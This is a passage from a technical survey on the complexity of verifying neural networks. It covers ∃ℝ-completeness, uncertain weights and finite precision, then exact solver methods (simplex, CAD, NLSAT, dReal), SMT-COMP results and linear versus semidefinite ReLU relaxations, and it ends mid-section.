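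Schaefer and colleagues explain that ∃ℝ lies between NP and PSPACE. It contains NP because a Boolean variable can be represented by a real variable p with the condition "p = 0 or p = 1". Canny showed that it lies within PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. Nobody has proved that ∃ℝ is larger than NP, though most researchers expect it to be.

One reason is that even checking a solution can be difficult. An example is the problem of deciding whether √a1 + … + √an is at least k, given positive integers a1, …, an and k. This problem has no unknowns to solve for, but nobody knows whether it is in NP. The obvious method computes the roots to enough digits to tell the sum from k, and no one has proved that polynomially many digits are always enough.

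### Queries with one quadratic inequality

Many practical properties need only one quadratic inequality, and such a query stays in NP if its linear constraints are non-strict. This follows from a theorem that Vavasis published in 1990, which puts quadratic programming in NP. Once one has guessed the activation pattern and the alternatives of every "or", the question is whether a quadratic function q is at most 0 somewhere on a polyhedron:

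1. If q has a lower bound on the polyhedron, it also has a minimum there.
2. Consider a point where q is smallest. Some linear constraints hold as equations at this point, and q cannot decrease in any direction that keeps them as equations. Its derivatives in these directions are therefore zero.
3. The derivatives of a quadratic function are linear, so these conditions are linear equations with rational coefficients. Some minimising point is therefore rational and short enough to serve as a certificate.
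4. If q has no lower bound, the certificate is a short starting point and a direction in which q decreases forever.

In Query B, for example, N is x1 + x2 on the activation pattern for positive inputs. The minimum of x1² + x2² subject to x1 + x2 ≥ 1.42 is 1.0082, at x1 = x2 = 0.71, so every point that meets the constraint lies outside the unit disc. The minimum is the same in the other quadrants by symmetry, so Query B is unsatisfiable.

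Robustness on a Euclidean ball, a Euclidean bound on how fast the output changes, and the braking-distance condition all fit this pattern. The Lyapunov condition also fits if the states come from a box with a smaller box cut out around the target, rather than from a ring with two curved boundaries. Query C doesn't fit because it has two quadratic inequalities, and its only witnesses are irrational.

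Deciding whether a quadratic equation has a solution on a polyhedron is no harder than deciding whether a quadratic inequality does. A quadratic function q is zero somewhere on the polyhedron exactly when it is at most 0 at one point and at least 0 at another, because it changes continuously between them. For example, z² − 2 is negative at z = 1 and positive at z = 2, so z² = 2 has a solution, and the proof doesn't need to represent √2.

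One quadratic inequality can still make a simple problem hard. For a network that returns its inputs, linear constraints alone give a linear program. But on the box [0, 1]ⁿ the inequality

(x1 − 1/2)² + … + (xn − 1/2)² ≥ n/4

forces every input to be 0 or 1, and the clauses of a 3SAT formula become linear constraints such as x1 + x2 + (1 − x3) ≥ 1. The problem is therefore NP-complete even without ReLUs. The direction of the inequality matters. With "≤", the allowed points form a ball, which is convex, and the problem remains solvable in polynomial time for an affine network.

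Inequalities of higher degree can also stay in NP. Wurm studies whether a network's output reveals its input, which he calls inversion resistance. The decision problem asks whether all allowed inputs with outputs in a given region lie within distance δ of each other. A counterexample is a pair of such inputs x and x′ with

|x1 − x1′|^p + … + |xn − xn′|^p > δ^p.

He proves that the problem is co-NP-complete for every fixed positive integer p, including the Euclidean case p = 2. The left side is a convex function. On the polyhedron for each pair of activation patterns, it is either unbounded or largest at a corner, and corners have short descriptions. For fractional powers such as p = 3/2, checking a corner would require comparing sums of roots, and membership in co-NP is open.

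With p = 4, this inequality has the same degree as the single equation that encodes all of ETR, so degree alone does not explain the jump to ∃ℝ. Wurm attributes the difference to whether the result of one product can be a factor in another. In inversion resistance, one convex inequality applies to variables that otherwise have only linear constraints. The ETR equation combines many smaller equations that can chain products in this way.

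### Uncertain weights

So far, the weights have been known constants. In a September 2026 preprint, Wurm considers weights that can be wrong, for example because radiation or an attacker changes values in memory, or because an analog chip stores every weight with a small error. Each weight then lies in an interval, and the query is whether some choice of weights and inputs produces a forbidden output.

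Verifying a network of identity nodes, which only multiply their inputs by weights and add the results, is a linear program when the weights are fixed and the constraints are linear. The problem becomes ∃ℝ-complete when the weights are uncertain, because each node then multiplies an unknown weight by an unknown value.

Wurm's proof starts from ETR-INV, a restricted form of ETR that Abrahamsen, Adamaszek and Miltzow had used to study how many guards an art gallery needs. All variables lie between 1/2 and 2, and only two kinds of constraint are allowed:

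a + b = c and a · b = 1.

These are enough because addition and reciprocals already give products. The translation into a network works as follows:

1. The network has one input, fixed at 1.
2. For each variable a, an edge with the uncertain weight a leads from the input to a node. The node's value is a · 1 = a.
3. For each constraint a · b = 1, a new uncertain weight q appears on two edges. One leads from the input to a node with value q, and the other leads from the node for a to a node with value q · a. The output condition requires that the first value equal b and the second equal 1.
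4. Each constraint a + b = c is already a linear condition on the nodes' values, so it goes into the output condition.

Suppose the constraints are a + a = b and a · b = 1. Then 2a² = 1, so a must be √2/2. A query with a few identity nodes and three uncertain weights can therefore have only irrational witnesses, even when all its intervals have rational ends, such as [0.70, 0.71] for a and [1.41, 1.42] for b and q.

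Making the intervals narrower does not remove the hardness. Abrahamsen, Miltzow and Seiferth showed that ETR-INV remains ∃ℝ-complete when every variable has its own very short interval. Wurm uses this to show that the intervals can be as narrow as P^(−c), where P is the number of weights and c is any fixed constant. With c = 2 and 1,000 weights, the width would be one millionth.

When the weights are uncertain, no polynomial-size mixed-integer encoding exists in general unless NP = ∃ℝ. For networks with ReLUs, deciding the corresponding safety property, that no fault leads to a forbidden output, is complete for ∀ℝ, the class of complements of problems in ∃ℝ.

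Wurm says he used a language model to draft arguments, but the reduction above is short enough to check by hand. It relies on using q in two places, which is realistic for convolutional networks because they apply the same weight at many positions in an image. Wurm leaves open whether the problem is as hard when every weight appears on only one edge, or when only one weight is uncertain.

Training is hard for the same reason, since the weights are unknowns. Abrahamsen, Kleist and Miltzow show by reduction from ETR-INV that deciding whether some weights bring the training error below a threshold is ∃ℝ-complete (*Training Neural Networks is ∃ℝ-complete*, 2021). This holds even for networks with identity activations, one hidden layer and three outputs.

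### Complexity by network and property

In papers from 2023 and 2024, Wurm showed how the complexity of verifying a network with fixed weights depends on its activation function. Verifying linear properties is in P for networks with identity activations, NP-complete for ReLU networks, and ∃ℝ-hard for networks with any nonlinear polynomial activation or the usual sigmoidal activations.

A reduction from ETR-INV shows this for squares. The network takes all the variables as inputs, and one hidden layer computes (a + b)² and (a − b)² for each constraint a · b = 1. A quarter of their difference is a · b, so the output condition requires this value to be 1. The sum and interval constraints are linear in the inputs.

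Sigmoids can multiply numbers from a bounded range, as the section on activation functions showed, so they can express ETR-INV too. But no known algorithm decides every query about sigmoid networks. An algorithm that decided every query with polynomial properties would also settle Tarski's problem, since formulas with only "there exists" are already as hard to decide as formulas in general, as Hankala and colleagues note.

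Hankala and colleagues show that when the constraints defining a counterexample to a sigmoid network's property are all strict inequalities, a rational counterexample exists if any does. A program that tries all rational inputs with increasing precision therefore finds a counterexample if there is one, but runs forever if the property holds.

The table gives the complexity of deciding whether a query is satisfiable. In the first two columns, the linear constraints are non-strict and joined by "and".

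| Network | Linear constraints | The same and one quadratic inequality | Any polynomial formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | P (linear programming) | NP-complete (Vavasis, with the reduction above) | ∃ℝ-complete (ETR itself) |
| ReLU | NP-complete (Sälzer and Lange) | NP-complete (Vavasis) | ∃ℝ-complete (contains ETR) |
| Squares | ∃ℝ-complete (Wurm) | ∃ℝ-complete (contains the linear case) | ∃ℝ-complete (contains ETR) |
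| Sigmoid | ∃ℝ-hard, decidability open (Wurm) | ∃ℝ-hard, decidability open (contains the linear case) | ∃ℝ-hard, decidability open (Hankala and colleagues) |
| Identity, uncertain weights | ∃ℝ-complete (Wurm) | ∃ℝ-complete (contains the linear case) | ∃ℝ-complete (contains ETR) |

Allowing "or" in the property changes only the top left cell. Linear constraints can then directly require each input to be 0 or 1, so verification becomes NP-complete even for the identity network.

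### What these classes do not predict

The complexity classes describe the hardest queries of each kind as their size grows without limit, and cannot be used to predict how long a particular query takes. The 3SAT reduction uses one input for every Boolean variable, so little follows from it about networks with many neurons but few inputs.

Ferlez and Shoukry (2020), in *Bounding the Complexity of Formally Verifying Neural Networks*, study this case. In a network with one hidden layer, every ReLU switches at a flat boundary through the input space. With n inputs and k ReLUs, these boundaries create at most

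C(k, 0) + C(k, 1) + … + C(k, n)

regions, where C(k, j) is the number of ways to choose j of the k boundaries. The network is affine on each region, so one can check the property there with linear programs. For 100 ReLUs and two inputs there are at most 5,051 regions, compared with 2^100 activation patterns. For ten inputs the limit is about 19 trillion. The running time is thus polynomial in the number of neurons for a fixed number of inputs, but exponential in the number of inputs.

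The same count works layer by layer. The cruise-control network of Demarchi and colleagues has three inputs and hidden layers of 20 and 10 ReLUs. The first layer creates at most 1,351 regions, and the second splits each of them into at most 176 parts. The network therefore has at most 237,776 regions, compared with more than a billion conceivable activation patterns. Each further layer multiplies the limit again. Ferlez and Shoukry point out that the number of regions can grow exponentially with the number of neurons in deep networks.

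Wurm cites a 2026 result by Soltanalian which suggests that hard queries do not depend on finely tuned weights. Under a standard assumption about randomised algorithms, no exact verifier for ReLU networks runs in expected polynomial time, even when random noise is added to every weight and bias.

An ∃ℝ-completeness result also concerns exact answers. Abrahamsen and colleagues say they do not know whether training remains as hard if an error slightly above the minimum is acceptable. They add that their proof assumes exact calculations, so it does not strictly apply to training with 32-bit or 8-bit numbers. They therefore regard the result as an indication of practical difficulty rather than proof of it.

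### Finite precision

If a network computes with 32-bit numbers, a counterexample with 1,000 inputs takes only 32,000 bits, and one can check it by running the network and evaluating the property. Queries about networks with squares or sigmoids are then in NP too, provided that the machine computes each activation in polynomial time. They are still NP-hard, because the 3SAT reduction works when every input is a single bit, even without the gadgets that force inputs to be 0 or 1.

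Finite precision has the same effect on uncertain weights. A memory fault in an 8-bit weight can produce only 256 values. One can guess the faulty weights and the activation pattern and then solve a linear program for the inputs, so the query is in NP. The ∃ℝ-completeness result therefore applies to analog chips, whose errors vary continuously, but not to bit flips in digital memory. Similarly, Wurm finds that repairing a network by changing a few of its weights is in the second level of the polynomial hierarchy if the new weights come from a finite grid. If they can be any real numbers in a given range, he can only place the problem one level above ∃ℝ in the corresponding hierarchy for real arithmetic.

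Finite precision does not always lower the complexity class. Wurm reports that Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer (2026) found verification to be PSPACE-complete for networks in fixed-point and floating-point arithmetic when properties can refer to the individual bits of a number. PSPACE contains ∃ℝ, so in the worst case these queries are at least as hard as polynomial queries over the real numbers.

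## How solvers decide linear and polynomial queries exactly

Once the activation pattern is fixed, a linear query about a ReLU network becomes a list of linear inequalities, and a polynomial query becomes a list that also includes polynomial inequalities. An exact solver must decide whether such a list has a solution, and it must avoid trying every pattern. Linear and polynomial solvers skip patterns in similar ways, but they use very different procedures for a single pattern, and most of the extra computation in polynomial arithmetic comes from those procedures.

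### Simplex on one activation pattern

SMT solvers use a version of the simplex method that only asks whether a solution exists. It names every sum of variables, so that each constraint becomes either an equation or a bound on one variable. Take Query B with the octagon in place of the disc, in the quadrant where x1 and x2 are nonnegative. One side of the octagon and the network's output give the rows

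s = x1 + x2 and y = x1 + x2,

with the bounds s ≤ 1.415 and y > 1.42. The solver then proceeds as follows:

1. It starts with x1 = x2 = 0. Both equations hold, but y is 0 and violates its bound.
2. It raises x1 until y is just above 1.42. For this it exchanges the roles of x1 and y, a step called a pivot, which turns the rows into x1 = y − x2 and s = y.
3. Now s is too large. The row s = y shows that s can only fall if y falls, but y is already as low as its bound allows. The constraints have no solution.

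The row s = y is enough for the proof because it gives y ≤ 1.415 in this quadrant. Simplex can need exponentially many pivots in the worst case, but Ehlers notes that it is often faster in practice than the polynomial-time methods for linear programs.

### Splits and tighter bounds

For a ReLU h = max(z, 0) whose phase is undecided, the solver splits the problem into the cases h = z and h = 0. Adding new equations for these cases is slow because simplex has to recompute its table. *Marabou 2.0* (Wu, Isac and colleagues, 2024) describes a verifier that avoids this by adding a variable a = h − z before the search begins, with a ≥ 0 and h ≥ 0. The solver can then make the ReLU active by adding only the bound a ≤ 0, or inactive by adding only h ≤ 0. In the paper's measurements, this reduced the running time of simplex by more than half.

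Some phases follow from earlier decisions and need no split. In N, making h1 active forces h2 to be inactive, and the same holds for h3 and h4. Ehlers's verifier, Planet, finds such phases by passing lower and upper bounds through the network after each decision. This takes time proportional to the size of the network, much less than solving a linear program.

Planet also uses linear constraints that hold before the solver has decided a phase. If z lies between l < 0 and u > 0, the output satisfies

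h ≤ u · (z − l)/(u − l).

On the box [−1, 1]², this gives h1 ≤ (x1 + 1)/2 and h2 ≤ (1 − x1)/2, so h1 + h2 ≤ 1. The same bound holds for h3 + h4, so y ≤ 2, which settles Query A without any split.

Better values of l and u make these constraints stronger. Before its search, Planet therefore minimises and maximises every variable subject to all the constraints, including the negated requirement, and repeats this with the new bounds. The gains from repetition can be small. Suppose a solver did the same in Query B, again with the octagon, after making h1 active:

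1. The constraints on h3 and h4 give y ≤ x1 + 1. Since y > 1.42, x1 must exceed 0.42.
2. The octagon then limits |x2| to 0.995 instead of 1.
3. With this limit, y ≤ x1 + 0.995, so x1 must exceed 0.425, and |x2| is at most 0.99.

Each round lowers the limit on |x2| by 0.005, and the contradiction appears after 116 rounds, whereas a single split on h3 produces the contradiction immediately. Planet stops repeating the rounds once the bounds change by less than 1.0 in total.

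The order of the splits matters too. Marabou measures how far a candidate solution is from satisfying all the ReLUs by adding up their violations. Each ReLU's violation is the smaller of a and h, because one of them has to be 0. If the total reaches 0, the candidate is a witness. Otherwise, Marabou splits on the ReLU that affects the total most. When it runs in parallel on a network with at most ten inputs, it splits the input intervals instead.

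### Learning from conflicts

When a combination of phases has no solution, usually only some of the phases are responsible. Planet looks for a small set of them with a method called elastic filtering:

1. Give the constraints of each decided node a slack variable, which allows them to fail by some amount.
2. Minimise a weighted sum of the slacks. Nodes whose slack is 0 did not contribute to the conflict in this solution.
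3. Set the largest slack to 0, so that this node's constraints must hold exactly, and solve again.
4. Stop when the program has no solution. The nodes whose slack is now fixed at 0 conflict by themselves.

The solver adds a clause that forbids this combination. In Query B, the first conflict gives the clause "h1 inactive or h3 inactive", which omits h2 and h4 because their phases follow from those of h1 and h3. In a network with 100 ReLUs, a clause about two of them would exclude 2^98 patterns, a quarter of the total. The solver next tries h3 inactive, which leads to a second conflict and the clause "h1 inactive or h3 active". Together the two clauses force h1 to be inactive, so the solver does not return to the half of the search where h1 was active.

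Planet also learns clauses from successful checks. When a partial pattern has a solution in the linear approximation, Planet minimises the sum of the undecided ReLUs' outputs. If the minimum is above 0, at least one undecided ReLU must be active, and Planet adds that as a clause. In N, the outputs sum to y, which must exceed 1.42, so Planet learns at the start that the four ReLUs cannot all be inactive.

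### How much the additional reasoning helps

Ehlers tested Planet on a network that predicts whether two vehicles will collide. The network has six inputs, 40 linear nodes, a max-pooling layer and 21 ReLUs. In each of 500 queries, the solver had to decide whether the prediction could change if every input changed by at most a given amount. With a one-hour limit, the SMT solver Yices and the optimisation solver Gurobi were too slow to be practical on the plain encoding. After Ehlers added Planet's linear constraints to their input, Gurobi became slightly faster than Planet on most queries, while Yices remained slower. Most of the improvement therefore came from the constraints rather than the specialised search. Ehlers cautions that Yices computes with exact fractions, whereas Planet and Gurobi use rounded numbers, so Yices does more work but gives more reliable answers.

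His second network recognises handwritten digits and has 1,341 nodes. He asked for an image whose score for the digit 2 exceeds every other score by a given margin.

| Margin | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | image found | 4 min 25 s |
| 30 | image found | 32 min 35 s |
| 35 | no answer | over 4 hours |
| 50 | no such image exists | 4 min 41 s |

The network and the number of patterns are the same in all four rows. The queries are hardest where the margin is close to the largest the network can produce. There, a rough approximation cannot exclude a solution, and solutions are rare.

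### Cylindrical algebraic decomposition

Simplex cannot handle the disc itself. The classical method for polynomial constraints is cylindrical algebraic decomposition (CAD), which Collins introduced in 1975. CAD divides the space of all variables into finitely many cells so that each polynomial in the formula has the same sign (positive, negative or zero) throughout a cell. The formula's truth value is therefore also constant within each cell, so testing one sample point per cell decides the query.

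In the first phase, projection, the method removes the variables one at a time until one is left. In the second, lifting, it adds them back and builds the cells. For example, Query B with the exact disc, again in the quadrant where y = x1 + x2, has four polynomials. Their zero sets are the lines x1 = 0 and x2 = 0, the circle x1² + x2² = 1, and the line x1 + x2 = c with c = 1.42.

Projection removes x2 by finding the values of x1 at which the arrangement of these curves changes. This happens where the circle starts and ends (x1 = −1 and 1), at x1 = 0, and where two curves cross. The line x1 + x2 = c crosses the x1 axis at 1.42. To find out whether it meets the disc, we put x2 = c − x1 into the disc's constraint and get

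2x1² − 2c · x1 + c² − 1 ≤ 0.

The left side is a parabola in x1 that opens upwards, so the inequality has a solution exactly when the parabola has a real root. Its discriminant is 8 − 4c², so the condition is c² ≤ 2. Here c² is 2.0164, so the line misses the disc. The values −1, 0, 1 and 1.42 divide the x1 axis into four points and five open intervals.

Lifting picks one value of x1 from each of these nine pieces. At x1 = 0.5, the polynomials are zero at x2 = −0.866, 0, 0.866 and 0.92, which gives another nine pieces. The disc requires x2 ≤ 0.866 and the negated requirement holds only if x2 > 0.92, so no piece satisfies both. The curves keep the same order for all x1 between 0 and 1, so this result holds for the whole interval. The complete decomposition has 55 cells, none of which satisfies the query.

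Query C shows why the points between the intervals need their own cells. The circle and the curve (x1 + x2)² = 2 meet where (2x1² − 1)² = 0. At the positive root, x1 = √2/2, the curves touch at x2 = √2/2, so (√2/2, √2/2) is a witness. A method that tested only the open intervals would miss this point and report the query as unsatisfiable.

### Why the cost is doubly exponential

Each projection step considers every pair of polynomials, because any two curves may cross, and every single polynomial, because a curve may turn back. From m polynomials this can produce m(m + 1)/2 new ones, whose degree can be the square of the old degree. Ten polynomials of degree 2 can therefore grow as follows:

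| Variables removed | Polynomials | Degree up to |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 2 |
| 1 | 55 | 4 |
| 2 | 1,540 | 16 |
| 3 | 1,186,570 | 256 |
| 4 | about 7 · 10^11 | 65,536 |

For m polynomials of degree d in n variables, the running time of CAD is at most (m · d)^(2^(k · n)) for some constant k, apart from a factor for the length of the coefficients. This bound is doubly exponential in n. Davenport and Heintz showed in 1988 that quantifier elimination cannot avoid such growth in general, because some formulas have no quantifier-free equivalent of less than doubly exponential length.

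A verification query only requires deciding satisfiability, which has a lower known bound. Grigoriev, Vorob'ev and Renegar found singly exponential algorithms, with running times of the form (m · d)^(k · n). But nobody has turned them into a competitive solver, because the constants in their exponents are so large that CAD is faster on problems of practical size.

The number of variables is thus the main concern, and a network encoding adds at least one for every neuron. N has two inputs but seven variables. The cruise-control network of Demarchi and colleagues, with three inputs and 30 ReLUs, has at least 34. A solver can avoid most of this growth by choosing the activation pattern first. All inner values are then affine functions of the inputs, and substituting them leaves polynomials in the inputs alone. The calculation for Query B above had only two variables because it used this substitution.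 With a controller that has two or three inputs, the problems left for CAD are small, although there may be many of them, but a 784-pixel image still leaves 784 variables, which is too many for CAD.

### Conflict-driven forms of CAD

A full decomposition computes many cells that have nothing to do with the query. Jovanović and de Moura's NLSAT procedure (2012) instead computes cells only around failed attempts. It assigns a value to one variable at a time. When no value is left for the next variable, it projects only the polynomials involved in the conflict and excludes the whole cell around the current values. In Query B's first quadrant it might proceed as follows:

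1. Try x1 = 0.5. The disc and the negated requirement leave no value for x2. Projecting these two constraints shows that the same conflict occurs for every x1 between −1 and 1, so the solver excludes that interval.
2. Try x1 = 2. The disc alone leaves no value for x2, and the same is true of every x1 above 1.
3. Try x1 = 1. The disc forces x2 = 0, but x2 has to exceed 0.42.

Since x1 cannot be negative in this quadrant, no value remains. Three conflicts have replaced the 55 cells.

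Cylindrical algebraic coverings, which Ábrahám, Davenport, England and Kremer published in 2021, use the same projections, but the solver collects intervals in which no solution can exist until they cover the whole line. At x1 = 0.5, for example, the negated requirement excludes every x2 up to 0.92 and the disc excludes every x2 above 0.866. Because the intervals may overlap, the solver doesn't have to work out the exact arrangement of all the curves. When they cover the x2 line, the solver turns the reason they cover it into an excluded interval for x1. Both methods still take doubly exponential time in the worst case. They save the most work when each conflict follows from a few constraints, which is often true of network encodings because each constraint involves only one neuron and its inputs.

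### Virtual substitution

When the polynomials have low degree, a solver can remove a variable x by virtual substitution, without building cells. The values of x that satisfy a list of polynomial constraints form points and intervals whose endpoints are roots of the polynomials. The solver therefore only needs to try each root, a point just to the right of each root, and a value below all the roots. It tries these values symbolically, using the formula for the roots.

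For 2x1² − 2c · x1 + c² − 1 ≤ 0, a very small x1 makes the left side positive, so this candidate fails. The smaller root is

x1 = (c − √(2 − c²))/2,

and it exists exactly when c² ≤ 2. This condition no longer contains x1, so the variable is gone. The constraints x1 ≥ 0 and x2 ≥ 0 don't change the result for positive c, since x1 = x2 = c/2 satisfies them whenever c² ≤ 2.

Virtual substitution is most useful for eliminating the first few variables. Substituting a root puts a square root into the other constraints, and the solver has to square terms to remove it. Squaring raises the degree of the remaining variables, which after several steps may be too high for a root formula. Solvers therefore often begin with virtual substitution and pass what remains to a form of CAD.

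### Incremental linearisation

Another approach keeps simplex as the main tool and adds facts about products only when a false witness shows that they are missing. Cimatti and colleagues developed it for SMT solvers under the name incremental linearisation. For Query B, the solver replaces x1² and x2² with new variables p1 and p2, and the disc becomes p1 + p2 ≤ 1. It then repeats three steps:

1. Solve the linear query. If it is unsatisfiable, so is the original.
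2. If there is a witness, check whether p1 = x1² and p2 = x2² really hold. If they do, the witness is genuine.
3. If they don't, add a linear inequality that every true square satisfies and this witness violates.

A typical inequality comes from a tangent to the parabola. Since (x − t)² is never negative, x² ≥ 2t · x − t² for every number t. With t = 0.71 for both variables, the two inequalities add up to

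p1 + p2 ≥ 1.42 · (x1 + x2) − 1.0082.

If x1 + x2 exceeds 1.42, the right side is more than 1.0082, which contradicts p1 + p2 ≤ 1. Two tangents are therefore enough to decide the first quadrant. With the disc's constraint, they also give x1 + x2 ≤ 1.4143, tighter than the octagon's 1.415. Each pair of tangents acts like one side of a polygon around the disc, and the false witnesses determine where the sides go. The solver may need several attempts before it tries points near (0.71, 0.71).

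Finitely many tangents at rational points cannot prove the tight bound y² ≤ 2, for the same reason that no rational polygon can, and simplex cannot return the irrational witnesses of Query C. Solvers therefore combine incremental linearisation with a complete method. The SMT solver cvc5, for example, combines it with cylindrical algebraic coverings.

Incremental linearisation also works for functions outside polynomial arithmetic. Wu and colleagues use it in Marabou for the sigmoid and tanh, adding linear constraints wherever a false witness does not lie on the function's curve. If this fails to decide a query, there is no complete procedure for these activations to use instead.

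### δ-complete solving

A solver can also allow a small error in one of its two answers. Gao, Avigad and Clarke defined δ-completeness in 2012, and the solver dReal implements it. The user chooses a small δ > 0, and the solver answers either "unsatisfiable", which is exact, or "δ-satisfiable", which means a solution exists after every constraint is relaxed by δ. The relaxation turns f ≥ 0 into f ≥ −δ and f = 0 into |f| ≤ δ. If the original query is unsatisfiable but the relaxed one has a solution, the solver may give either answer.

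dReal works with boxes. It calculates which output values are possible on a box, discards the box if they rule out a solution, and otherwise shrinks or splits it. In Query B's first quadrant, suppose that x1 lies between a and a + w. The disc then allows x2 up to √(1 − a²), so y is at most √2 + w. Intervals narrower than 0.0057 are enough to exclude y > 1.42, and fewer than 180 of them cover the range from 0 to 1. A smaller gap between the threshold and the maximum would require more intervals, and every additional input can multiply their number.

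The method needs bounds on all variables, but it also handles the exponential and the sine, so it accepts sigmoid networks and power-flow equations with angles. It does not answer Tarski's question about exact decisions, because δ-completeness permits either answer in borderline cases.

Query C is such a case. It is satisfiable, so dReal must answer "δ-satisfiable". But with δ = 0.001, dReal may give the same answer when the requirement is y² ≥ 2.002, which no point of the disc satisfies. The relaxed disc allows y² to reach 2.002, and the relaxed requirement is only y² ≥ 2.001. The answer therefore does not establish that Query C has a solution. Running the network on the suggested input doesn't help either, since Query C has no rational witness.

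The answer to Query B is reliable if δ is small enough. With δ = 0.0001, relaxing the disc, the requirement and the network's five equations together changes the comparison by less than 0.0007. The gap between √2 and 1.42 is almost 0.006, so the relaxed query is also unsatisfiable, and dReal has to answer "unsatisfiable". But in a deep network, an error of δ in an early layer can grow much larger as it passes through the weights of every later layer. The same δ then allows more false alarms, though an "unsatisfiable" answer is still always correct.

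### Competition results

SMT solvers compete every year at SMT-COMP, where they get 20 minutes for each instance. In the single-query track, a solver only has to answer "satisfiable" or "unsatisfiable". In the model validation track, every instance is satisfiable, and the solver also has to print a solution that a checker accepts. The single-query figures come from SMT-COMP's *QF_LRA (Single Query Track)* (2024) and SMT-COMP's *QF_NRA (Single Query Track)* (2024). The model validation figures come from SMT-COMP's *QF_LRA (Model Validation Track)* (2025) and the polynomial results of SMT-COMP (2025).

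| Track | Arithmetic | Instances | Best solver | Second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single query, 2024 | linear | 595 | OpenSMT, 574 (96.5%) | cvc5, 552 (92.8%) |
| Single query, 2024 | polynomial | 3,104 | Z3-alpha, 2,813 (90.6%) | cvc5, 2,788 (89.8%) |
| Model validation, 2025 | linear | 497 | OpenSMT, 483 (97.2%) | Yices2, 482 (97.0%) |
| Model validation, 2025 | polynomial | 2,777 | SMT-RAT, 2,090 (75.3%) | cvc5, 2,017 (72.6%) |

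The linear and polynomial instances in the single-query results are too different to show how much harder polynomial arithmetic is than linear arithmetic. It looks only slightly harder in these results, and on the instances that cvc5 solved, the solver averaged 64 seconds for linear ones and 38 seconds for polynomial ones. Polynomial arithmetic includes all of linear arithmetic, so this difference must come from the instances. Many polynomial problems in the solvers' common library come from proofs of mathematical inequalities and have only a few variables, while a network encoding has at least as many variables as the network has neurons.

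Comparing solvers within one set of instances is safer than comparing them across sets. Z3-alpha solved the most polynomial instances overall, but cvc5 proved more of them unsatisfiable (1,428 to Z3-alpha's 1,395), and certifying a property requires an unsatisfiable result.

The larger gap in model validation may be partly because polynomial solutions can be irrational, which makes them harder to print and check. SMT-RAT left 687 polynomial instances unsolved, but only 161 of these were timeouts. cvc5 left 760 unsolved, of which 188 were timeouts. The results do not include the reasons for the other failures. In the linear track, all 14 of OpenSMT's unsolved instances were timeouts.

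### General solvers on network encodings

The evidence on neural networks is older and concerns small ones. Ehlers cites a 2015 experiment by Scheibler and colleagues in which a network with a nonlinear activation function balances an inverted pendulum. They used iSAT3, an SMT solver that works with intervals, and extended it to handle these queries better. Networks with 26 nodes were already challenging. Part of the difficulty came from the rest of the query, which included the pendulum's nonlinear equations of motion and followed the system over several time steps.

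Teuber and colleagues tested general solvers on a case this result does not cover, in which the network is piecewise linear and the only products are in the property, as in Query B. They compared these solvers with their own tool, Mosaic, which splits a polynomial query into linear ones.

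## Linear and semidefinite relaxations compared

An exact solver may have to split on every undecided ReLU, whereas a relaxation bounds the output without splitting. If the bound is too loose to settle the query, the verifier can split on a ReLU and compute a new bound for each case. The linear and polynomial descriptions of the ReLU lead to different relaxations.

### The triangle relaxation

Suppose that a ReLU h = max(z, 0) has an input z between l < 0 and u > 0. The triangle relaxation consists of three inequalities:

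h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ u · (z − l)/(u − l).

The three inequalities describe a triangle with corners (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u), the smallest convex set that contains the ReLU's graph on this interval. Ehlers's verifier Planet adds the third inequality to its queries. If we relax every undecided ReLU this way, the whole network becomes one linear program, whose maximum is an upper bound on the network's output.

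On the box, the relaxation gives the exact maximum of N, which is 2. On the unit disc it also gives 2, but the true maximum is √2. At x1 = x2 = 0 it allows each of the four ReLUs to output 1/2, so y can be 2, whereas N(0, 0) is 0. This false witness lies at the centre of the disc, so describing the disc more accurately doesn't help with Query B. The octagon was enough earlier only because the solver used it with the exact network.

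### Replacing products with matrix entries

The polynomial form of the ReLU is h ≥ 0, h ≥ z and h² = z · h. Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples*, turn it into a convex problem as follows:

1. Collect the number 1 and the variables in a list, here 1, z and h, and arrange all products of two list members in a matrix. Give each product its own variable: Z for z², M for z · h and H for h².
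2. Rewrite the constraints with these variables. The equation h² = z · h becomes H = M. The bounds on z are equivalent to (z − l) · (z − u) ≤ 0, which becomes Z ≤ (l + u) · z − l · u. All constraints are now linear.
3. Drop the requirement that Z, M and H really are products. Instead, require the matrix to be positive semidefinite.

| | 1 | z | h |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 1 | z | h |
| **z** | z | Z | M |
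| **h** | h | M | H |

The matrix is positive semidefinite if, for all constants a, b and c, expanding (a + b · z + c · h)² and replacing the products with matrix entries gives a nonnegative number. True products satisfy this condition because a square is never negative, so step 3 gives a relaxation. A semidefinite program (SDP) is the problem of optimising a linear function under linear constraints and this condition. Solvers can approximate its optimum in polynomial time.

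The matrices that satisfy the condition can also be interpreted as averages over several points. For example, Z can be the average of z², and the constraints then only have to hold on average.

### One neuron

For z between −1 and 1, the bound in step 2 is Z ≤ 1. Let s be the square root of Z. Expanding (s + z − 2h)² and replacing the products gives

2Z + 2s · z − 4s · h + 4H − 4M ≥ 0.

Because H = M, the last two terms cancel, and dividing by 4s leaves h ≤ (z + s)/2. Since s is at most 1, h is at most (z + 1)/2, which is the upper edge of the triangle. At z = 0, both relaxations therefore allow h to reach 1/2. The point (0, 1/2) is the average of (−1, 0) and (1, 1), both of which lie on the ReLU's graph.

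If the interval is not centred at 0, the semidefinite relaxation is looser. When z ranges from −1 to 3, for example, it allows h up to √3/2 ≈ 0.866 at z = 0, while the triangle relaxation allows only 0.75. Raghunathan and colleagues also find the triangle tighter for a single ReLU. Any advantage of the semidefinite relaxation must therefore come from relations between neurons.

### Two neurons

Their example has the inputs x1 and x2 between −1 and 1 (after rescaling) and the neurons

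h1 = max(x1 + x2, 0) and h2 = max(x1 − x2, 0).

The true maximum of h1 + h2 is 2. The triangle relaxation bounds each neuron separately. Each neuron's input ranges from −2 to 2, so h1 ≤ (x1 + x2)/2 + 1 and h2 ≤ (x1 − x2)/2 + 1. Adding these gives h1 + h2 ≤ x1 + 2, so the relaxation's upper bound is 3.

In the semidefinite relaxation, the neurons share a matrix. Let Z1 and Z2 be the entries for (x1 + x2)² and (x1 − x2)². Their sum equals twice the entries for x1² and x2² together, so it is at most 4. The one-neuron bound applies to each neuron, which gives

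h1 + h2 ≤ x1 + (√Z1 + √Z2)/2 ≤ 1 + √2 ≈ 2.41.

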